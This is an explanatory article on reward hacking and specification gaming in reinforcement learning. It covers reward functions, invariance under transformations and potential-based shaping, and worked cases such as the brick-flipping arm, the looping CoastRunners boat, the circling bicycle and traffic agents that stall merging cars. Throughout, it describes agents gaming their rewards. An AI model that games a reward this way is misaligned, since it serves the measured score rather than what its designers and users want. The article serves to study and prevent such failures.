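# How fixed reward functions are satisfied in ways their designers did not intend

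## What an optimiser receives when it is given a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A cost function is the same rule with the sign reversed. Engineers write reward functions to set tasks for machines. An optimiser is any process that searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward, such as a planning program inside a robot or a training run that adjusts a neural network over millions of attempts. The search sometimes finds behaviour that scores very well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. This happens even when a person wrote the function by hand, the code has no bugs and the optimiser computes every number correctly.

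The textbook example is a vacuum cleaner. In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) write that if a cleaning agent is measured by the dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in a later edition has a simpler version, in which the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. The book uses the term "performance measure" where this literature now mostly uses "reward".

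Suppose the room holds 10 units of dirt. The machine collects one unit per step and earns one point for each, while emptying its bag onto the floor takes one step and earns nothing. Over 100 steps, a machine that cleans the room and stops earns 10 points. A machine that empties its bag whenever the floor is bare earns 10 points in the first 10 steps and 10 more in every 11 steps after that, so it has 90 by step 98. It uses the last two steps to empty the bag again and collect one unit, for a total of 91, the most any schedule can earn.

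*Intelligent Agents* suggests instead awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. If the ten units lie on ten squares, and dumping dirties all ten again, then without the penalties the machine that cleans once and stops now scores 955 over the 100 steps, and the dumping machine scores 496. The machine, the room and the search are the same as before. The new measure still omits some things a householder might care about. *Intelligent Agents* notes that an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks.

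### States, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step *t*, the agent is in a state, such as a particular distribution of dirt and a particular amount in the bag, and takes an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

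The optimiser's target is the sum of rewards over time, called the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite if the rewards are bounded. When a task has a definite last step, engineers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards, as in the vacuum cleaner's total of 91. The world or the policy usually involves some chance, so the optimiser compares policies by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen.

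The dumping vacuum cleaner still earns a higher return when rewards are discounted, for every γ greater than zero. The two machines earn the same rewards for the first ten steps, and after that only the dumping machine earns any.

### Only the ranking of policies matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that expected return ranks all possible policies. An optimal policy is one at the top of this ranking, and an optimiser that maximises exactly needs nothing else from the reward function.

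One can check this by changing the rewards and seeing whether the order changes. Multiplying every reward by 5 gives the two vacuum cleaners 50 and 455 instead of 10 and 91. Adding 3 to every reward gives them 310 and 391 over the same 100 steps. Adding a constant *c* to every reward raises every policy's total here by 100*c*, and its return over an infinite discounted future by *c*/(1 − γ), so no policy overtakes another. The units and zero point of a reward therefore have no meaning in themselves, and a reward of −1 is a punishment only relative to the other rewards the agent could have received.

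The result for added constants requires that the length of the task not depend on what the agent does. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent gets out, the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step inside the maze worth 1, and the best policy is then never to leave.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function always leave the optimal policy unchanged. Besides multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, the designer may assign any value to each state and add, at every transition, the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is harmless because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.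 Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change may make a worse policy optimal. A designer who adjusts a reward by feel therefore has no general assurance that the ranking of policies will stay the same.

For optimisers that do not maximise exactly, the size of the gaps between rewards can matter as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues describe a policy that picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's advantage over the alternatives. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes such a policy much more likely to pick the action with the greatest advantage. However, the size of a gap contains no more information about the designer's purpose than the order does.

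Nothing else about the program has any effect. Two pieces of code that return the same number for every transition are the same reward function, however different they look. A programmer may name the variable `cleanliness` and write a comment above it explaining that the family wants a clean floor. Rename the variable `x7`, delete the comment, and the optimiser produces the same policy. (The case is different if the agent is a language model that has the source code in front of it as text, because the comment is then part of what it observes.)

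### In what sense a reward is an instruction

Sutton and Barto call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the robot what you want it to achieve" and say it is the wrong place to communicate how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them but lose the game. *Intelligent Agents* likewise advises designers to measure what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave.

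A designer who writes a reward function is trying to communicate a goal, but the optimiser only executes the function. A person told to pick up the dirt fills in the rest from what they know about floors, employers and why anyone wants dirt picked up. With a reward function, the program reads the state and the function returns 1 or 0. The optimiser adds that number to a total, compares the total with those of other policies and keeps the policy with the highest. None of these steps takes the designer's meaning as an input, so a doubt about that meaning cannot arise at any of them.

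An agent that knows its own reward function is in no better position. Sutton and Barto note that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards are computed. They place the computation outside the agent only because the agent should not be able to change it at will. If the vacuum cleaner knew the formula perfectly, it would just find the 91-point schedule more quickly.

One of their exercises shows the same problem arising from something the designer left out. A designer wants a robot to run a maze and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while the robot stops getting better at escaping, because every run that eventually gets out has a return of exactly 1, whether it took twenty steps or twenty thousand. The designer wanted speed and surely thought that was obvious, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Either a discount rate below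 1 or a negative reward for each step would give quick escapes a higher return than slow ones.

### Planning with a reward and training on one

Engineers use reward functions in two different ways, and the difference matters for what goes wrong.

A planner evaluates the reward function while it is deciding what to do. It uses a world model, an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, to lay out possible sequences of actions as a tree. It adds up the rewards along each branch, estimates the reward beyond the last step and takes the first action of the best branch. Replacing the function may therefore change the very next action. If the vacuum cleaner is a planner and its model includes the fact that opening the bag puts dirt on the floor, it can discover the dumping trick without having tried it. It only has to look two steps ahead, to dumping the dirt and then collecting it.

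In training, the agent acts, the reward function scores what happened, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Sutton and Barto describe a simple method that keeps an average of the returns that followed each action in each state. A vacuum cleaner that learns this way has to empty its bag by accident at least once before reward can favour the habit. The manufacturer then ships the policy, so a machine that had learned to dump dirt would keep doing so even if the engineers deleted the reward function at the end of training. Whether such a trained system is itself pursuing reward is contested.

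Both kinds of optimiser approximate in practice. Sutton and Barto say an exact solution would require accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power, and states that leave out nothing relevant. The computing power needed is enough to make an exact solution to backgammon impractical, since the game has about 10^20 states and would have taken thousands of years to solve on the computers of the time. Approximation can hide a bad reward function. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended. A vacuum cleaner too crude to discover dumping would clean the floor and stop, and its designer would conclude that the reward was fine.

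### Hard-coded, learned and uncertain rewards

A hard-coded reward is one that people specify as a program or a formula, such as the vacuum cleaner's point per unit of dirt or a chess program's +1 for a win.

A learned reward is a model that engineers fit to data about what people want, such as expert demonstrations or judgements about which of two runs went better. Skalse and colleagues explain that this can work for tasks where writing a reward by hand would be infeasible. But if two reward functions would lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This is a problem only if the two would lead the new agent to behave differently.

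An agent that is uncertain about its reward keeps several candidate reward functions, assigns each a probability, and can revise those probabilities as it sees more of what people do. This changes what the optimiser has to work with. Learning a reward function without keeping this uncertainty changes it less, because once engineers have fitted the reward model and frozen it, the optimiser again searches for high values of a fixed function.

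### The written reward and the intended one

Whenever a designer sets a task, there are two reward functions. The intended reward would rank behaviours as the designer does, but usually nobody has written it down. The written reward is the one the optimiser receives. Much of the literature calls these the "true" and "proxy" rewards. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, using terms from Ortega and Maini. The ideal specification is what the designer intended, the design specification is what the designer implemented, and misspecification is the gap between them. The paper also describes a common division of labour in which one first defines an objective and then optimises it. Reward hacking is a failure at the first stage that becomes visible at the second.

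Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification too, and they point out that whether there is a fault at all depends on what the person wants. If a researcher is using a video game to test learning algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole has passed the test, but the same ingenuity is a nuisance to someone who wanted the task done.

A trained agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It earned positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent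 followed this bot too, steering skilfully around the obstacles and collecting one negative reward after another, although it could observe its past rewards. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When they instead flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck, which reduced its score less than following the wrong bot did.

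The two failures can be told apart by how much written reward the bad behaviour earns. The dumping vacuum cleaner earns 91, the most available, while the agent that follows the wrong bot earns less than it would by standing still. A better reward function would fix the vacuum cleaner but not the agent, whose reward function already penalised the mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system. Some ordinary improvements can also make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned reward model with a systematic bias. A more accurate model of the world will make that policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

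The distinction is less clear if the specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, as it does for both Krakovna and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept gathering shields in longer episodes even after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. One could fairly say that the first agent's designers specified the task badly by making the episodes too short. But they did not need to change the reward to fix the problem, and an inquiry into reward functions should separate such cases from those where the reward itself must be rewritten.

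People worried about the gap between the written and the intended reward before anyone had built a machine that could exploit it on a large scale. When the mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured on automation in December 1959, draughts programs chose their moves by a weighted score of features such as pieces gained and mobility, and some could already beat their programmers. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener imagined a machine that learned to conduct a war by playing war games. He wrote that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

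Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once they have started it, they should check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People can still step in when a vacuum cleaner empties itself onto the carpet, by switching it off. Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

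## Measured quantities that stand in for what the designer meant

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory wanted to make money, and the machine maximised output. Some substitution of this kind is unavoidable, because a reward program can read only the variables that engineers pass to it. These might be the angles of a robot's joints, the positions of two bricks or the speeds of some cars. None of them is "stacked", "fast" or "safe". Before such a word can affect the reward, somebody has to replace it with a calculation on the variables. (If the system learns its own internal representation of the world, even the meaning of a variable can shift while the formula stays the same.)

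Designers choose a measurement by imagining cases. A stacked brick is high up and a dropped brick lies on the table, so measuring height separates the two. The optimiser searches over every situation the agent can bring about, including those the designer didn't imagine. If an unintended situation also gives a high measurement and is easier to reach than the intended one, the optimiser will probably end up there. The designer's checks are unlikely to catch this because they use the same imagined cases. Software engineers run the same risk when they take passing a set of tests to mean that a program works.

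### Stacking one brick on another

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. The reward function took the bricks' positions directly from the simulator, so sensor error did not cause the behavior described below.

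The most direct reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. An arm moving at random almost never stacks two bricks, and the agent learned nothing with this reward alone. The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping that is meant to speed up learning. They gave 0.125 when the fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 when the arm had grasped it and 1 for the finished stack. The version that worked also had smoothly varying rewards for moving the hand towards the first brick and the first brick towards the second.

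Each of these steps needed its own measurement. The designers defined "grasped" as "at least 3 cm above the table", reasoning that the brick could get there only if the arm was holding it. The formula has no variable for whether the fingers have closed around anything.

With one of the rewards the researchers tried along the way, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues explain more fully that the arm was rewarded, when not touching the brick, for the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over raises that face from table level to a full brick's height above the table. The designers presumably pictured the brick staying the right way up, in which case a high bottom face does mean a raised brick. Flipping is also much easier than gripping, lifting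 and aligning, so a learning arm is likely to discover it first.

Popov and colleagues do not describe the repair itself, but they do give the formulas they ended up with. These measure distances to the first brick from a point roughly at its centre, which stays at about the same height when the brick turns over. The test for "stacked" compares that point, $s^{B1}$, with a target point $s^{B2}$ just above the second brick, where the centre of a properly stacked brick would be:

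$$\text{stacked} \iff \left|\left[C\,(s^{B1}-s^{B2})\right]_i\right| < \Delta_i \quad \text{for } i = x, y, z$$

The matrix *C* expresses the difference in the second brick's own coordinates, so the test still works after someone nudges or turns that brick. The numbers Δ are the tolerances in each direction.

This is a far better measurement of "stacked", but it checks only position, not which way up the first brick is or whether the fingers have let go. These omissions may do no harm if the tolerances are tight enough, because the bricks would have to interlock before the centre came low enough to count. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick, and each such condition excludes a wrong outcome that somebody has already thought of.

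Popov and colleagues ran into two other problems while designing the intermediate rewards. Some arms learned a grip that was no use for stacking, and others held on to the brick because letting go would have interrupted the grasping reward. The researchers found they could do without these rewards if they started each attempt at a random point along a run by an already trained controller. A reward of 1 for a finished stack was then enough for the arm to learn the whole task within a million time steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. With this method, the designer only has to measure whether the brick is stacked, but needs a controller or a human demonstrator who can already do at least part of the task.

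Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, had met the same difficulty with a much simpler measurement. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), he bred simulated creatures by repeatedly keeping and mutating the ones that scored best. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored them on speed. A tall creature can score well by toppling over, because its body covers ground quickly as it falls. To prevent this, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped falling, and only then started measuring its speed.

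### Nine faulty rewards and their intended counterparts

Stories like these are hard to generalise from because people rarely write up the rewards that worked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each of several simulated tasks, they defined an intended reward and a deliberately faulty one, trained agents on the faulty one and scored them on both.

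"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) sorts faults in written rewards into three types and illustrates them with road traffic. In misweighting, the reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, a city may want short commutes and little hard acceleration, which increases carbon emissions, but the reward penalizes acceleration too lightly. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time as a measure of congestion. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

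Pan and colleagues used four environments. In the traffic simulator, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars among others that followed a standard model of human driving. In a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, it received test results each day and could raise, lower or maintain the level of social distancing. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it received four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. The researchers varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, which differed by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment.

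| Environment | Fault in the written reward | Type | Did the intended reward fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
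| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of score | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine written rewards led to a fall in the intended reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. Misweighting lowered the intended reward in one of four cases, and ontological errors lowered it in three of four. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding the wrong quantity is more dangerous than giving the right quantities the wrong weights, although nine cases are too few to establish it. The types also overlap. Leaving out political cost is classified here as an ontological error, but it could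 equally be a misweighting with a weight of zero, and a separate theory estimates the harm from omitting considerations.

The clearest sudden drop happened where cars from a slip road merged onto a highway. The designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

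Some invented numbers show why this scores well. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and each covers a 1,200-metre stretch in 60 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 24 metres per second and take 50 seconds each. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.8, but if the waiting car is stuck for ten minutes, the average commute also rises, from 60 seconds to at least 77.5. A stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its passengers' delay has no upper limit. A higher average speed means a shorter average commute as long as every car is moving, and the designers of such a reward would naturally picture moving cars.

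In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks improved on both the written reward, for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and the intended one, the game score. They shot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. Even so, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting anyone.

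In the other two environments, it is less obvious that anything went wrong. In the epidemic environment, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. This policy scores lower on the intended reward because restrictions are unpopular while few people are visibly ill, but many public health officials would prefer it. In the diabetes simulator, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the safer treatment cost more. This is a failure only for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. In each case the "intended" reward is a formula that the researchers chose, and a different choice would have changed the count of five.

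The count also depends on how the agents are made more capable. The Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when the researchers trained an Atari agent for longer on a reward with the same fault, the written and intended rewards both rose at first, and then the intended reward fell. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely left the written reward about the same and lowered the intended one. More frequent testing in the epidemic had a similar but smaller effect. In both cases, an engineer who watched only the written reward would not have noticed the problem.

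Reward hacking can occur even when the written reward correlates positively with the intended one. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the policy's best written score. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but still clearly positive in most cases, including some where reward hacking occurred. Among the pairs they examined, the only negative correlation was for average speed as a stand-in for commute time. A correlation describes only the situations that one policy visits, and training changes those situations. Measuring it is still useful, because the most strongly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

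The experiments support what Krakovna and colleagues observed about better optimisers and loopholes. They also show that the change can come with little warning, since extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. The researchers made these rewards faulty on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often designers go wrong when they are trying to get the reward right.

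Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan built on the point about correlation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They defined reward hacking as occurring when a written reward correlates with the intended one under some reference policy but stops doing so under optimisation. Using the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks again, they found that penalising a new policy for reaching situations the reference policy rarely visits helped, and worked better than the more usual penalty for choosing different actions from the reference policy.

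### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A designer might have less trouble with a precise concept than with a vague one like congestion. A speed limit is about as precise as law gets, since it compares one number with another. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at a Stanford conference in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how well a speed limit can be translated into code.

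In one experiment, 52 programmers received the speeds recorded by a car's on-board computer during an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Each wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica, in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), describes them as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks for the work. One group was asked to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had both checked.

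All the programs processed the same drive. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of this variation came from questions that a police officer with a speed gun never has to answer. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver does 57 mph in a 55 mph zone for three minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. If it treats an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, it issues one, and if it allows the 5 mph of leeway that many officers do, it issues none. The statute doesn't specify which rule to use, so the programmers have to choose. They also have to decide how to handle hills, which pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

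The experiment contained no optimiser, so it is not evidence of reward hacking. But each version of the code would give a driver who cared only about avoiding tickets a different reason to speed. With one ticket per stretch of speeding, a driver already over the limit should stay over it, because slowing down and speeding up again would bring a second ticket. With one ticket per reading, the same driver could get fewer tickets by going faster, since less time on the road means fewer readings. With 5 mph of leeway, the driver could treat 60 mph as the limit.

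Shay and colleagues recommend that whoever has the authority to make a rule also write a software specification and have the program tested rigorously. Someone better suited would then make the decisions, but all of them would still have to be made in advance. Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement "you have to be able to predict different circumstances", whereas people applying a law can use discretion afterwards. A designer may also knowingly depart from the wording of a clear rule, as *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds in baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes.

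Including an expert does not seem to be enough either. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The mixed teams also mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law out to be stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors in their own tools.

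Sometimes the wording of a rule is at fault before anyone writes code. The European regulation on lorry drivers' hours is meant to keep tired people off the road, but it works by defining driving periods and the rests between them. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) constructs a driving pattern that satisfies the text but would leave a driver exhausted after nine hours. The paper suggests that the drafters never considered this possibility.

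Lawyers can avoid this problem by using standards, which a hard-coded reward cannot do. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, contrasts rules, such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour", with standards, such as "drive reasonably". A driver who follows the rule may get a dying passenger to hospital too late, while the standard leaves room for the emergency. Nay notes that listing every exception to a rule is impractical in all but the simplest environments. A standard, however, needs someone to judge what is reasonable in each case. A programmer who wants to reward reasonable driving must still define it in code, and will probably start by measuring speed.

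The 52 programmers could see the consequences of their choices. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that after the experiment, the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive on roads policed by the programs they had written. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

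## Rewards summed over time

A reward can measure the right thing at every step and still favour the wrong course of action, because the optimiser compares total rewards. If an agent can repeatedly collect a small reward meant to guide it towards a goal, the sum may exceed the reward for reaching that goal.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included it in a set of racing games used to test learning algorithms, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

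The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the 20% doesn't show that the agent beat them at something both were attempting. OpenAI's other comparison is more informative: the agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. More training would therefore not have fixed the behaviour, since even a perfect optimiser would not have gone back to the course.

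Each reward in this game looks sensible on its own. A boat that is racing properly passes targets along the way, so hitting one for the first time is a reasonable sign of progress, but hitting it for the fiftieth time adds just as many points.

### What a loop is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a boat in the lagoon hits a target worth 1 now and another every third step from then on, for ever, and the discount rate is 0.99. Its return is

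$$1 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^6 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^3} \approx 33.7$$

Suppose also that the finish line is 20 steps away with no targets on the way, and that crossing it earns a bonus of 10 and ends the race. Going straight there has a return of 10 × 0.99^20, or about 8.2. The bonus would have to exceed about 41 for finishing to have the higher return. A designer who compared one finish with one target might think 10 was enough, because it is ten times the reward for a target.

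The boat never leaves the lagoon because every lap brings it back to the same choice with the same rewards. If circling once more is better than heading for the finish now, it will be better after the next lap too. With a time limit and no discounting, the best plan would be to circle until 20 steps remained and then head for the finish, because the boat could earn only six or seven more points by circling for those 20 steps.

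A finishing bonus of 10 is too small at any discount rate. The lowest threshold is about 19.5, at a rate near 0.954. At 0.999 the bonus would have to exceed 340, because distant laps count for more. At 0.8 it would have to exceed about 178, because the finish is too far off to count for much.

The threshold of 41 depends on how often the targets come back. If they came back every second step instead of every third, it would be 61. To set the bonus correctly, a designer has to know the highest-reward loop in the environment, which is what the optimiser is used to find.

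### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm remark that the reward function did reward this behaviour, and that circles of a certain size are also physically very stable on a bicycle.

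To see why the agent circles, suppose it earns a point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no discounting. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half and takes it 60 metres back on the other without losing points, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, the bicycle has earned more than it would have by riding to the goal. A perfect circle around the goal would have earned nothing, because it never gets closer to the goal, although many later papers say that this is what the bicycle did.

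The bicycle's reward for progress was an example of reward shaping, as were the extra rewards for the Lego arm. Shaping often works. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says shaping contributed to what were then the best results on the video game Dota 2, but it also describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

The idea comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Once the dog has mastered a stage, the trainer stops giving treats for it, so a dog that kept walking in and out of the closet would soon get nothing. A fixed reward function keeps rewarding every stage at the original rate, so its designer has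 to rule out this kind of repetition in advance.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

A simple fix for the bicycle's problem is to subtract a point for every metre it moves away from the goal. A lap then gains 60 points and loses 60. The harmless adjustment from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* generalizes this fix. It assigns a value to each state and adds the change in that value to the reward.

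In a 2016 lecture on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Toryn Klassen gave the example of a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step in either direction earns −1, and the last step into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Klassen then numbered the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and, instead of the fixed bonus, added the change in this number to the reward for each step. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so going forward and back totals −2, as it did before any shaping.

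Ng, Harada and Russell call such a number the potential of a state and write it Φ(*s*). With discounting, the addition for a move from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with these additions if and only if it is optimal without them. Klassen's slides prove it from the equation that defines optimal values, but one can also see it by adding up the shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

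$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes γΦ(*s*₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(*s*₂) and the third takes that away. After *n* steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

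If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term with γⁿ goes to zero as *n* grows. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns. A policy close to the best with shaping is therefore equally close without it, which matters in practice because optimisers seldom reach the best policy.

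An agent gains no shaping reward overall by going round a loop. When γ is 1, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero because the path ends at the same potential it started from. When γ is below 1, a single loop may produce a small gain or loss, but it also delays all later shaping rewards, and the total over the whole future is still −Φ(*s*₀).

In tasks that end, the sum stops at a final state and leaves the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ). The designer has to give every final state a potential of zero, because otherwise this term rewards the agent for ending the task in one place, or at one time, rather than another. If a boat's potential is its distance along the course, for example, the step across the finish line must subtract most of what the earlier steps added. Without discounting, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

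The theorem holds for any potential, so the designer can choose one that helps the agent learn. The best choice is the value of each state, meaning the return that an optimal policy would earn from there on. This would make learning easy because the agent would only have to look one step ahead. A best action would have an expected shaped reward of zero, and any worse action would have a negative one. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, but a rough estimate can still help. In one experiment by Ng, Harada and Russell, an agent had to cross a grid from corner to corner. It received a reward of −1 per step, and its moves succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated the value of each state as minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. They report that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

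Their converse result is that any other change may make a worse policy optimal, but a particular bonus may still be harmless in the environment where a designer uses it. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial and trace the method to work by Porteus in 1975.

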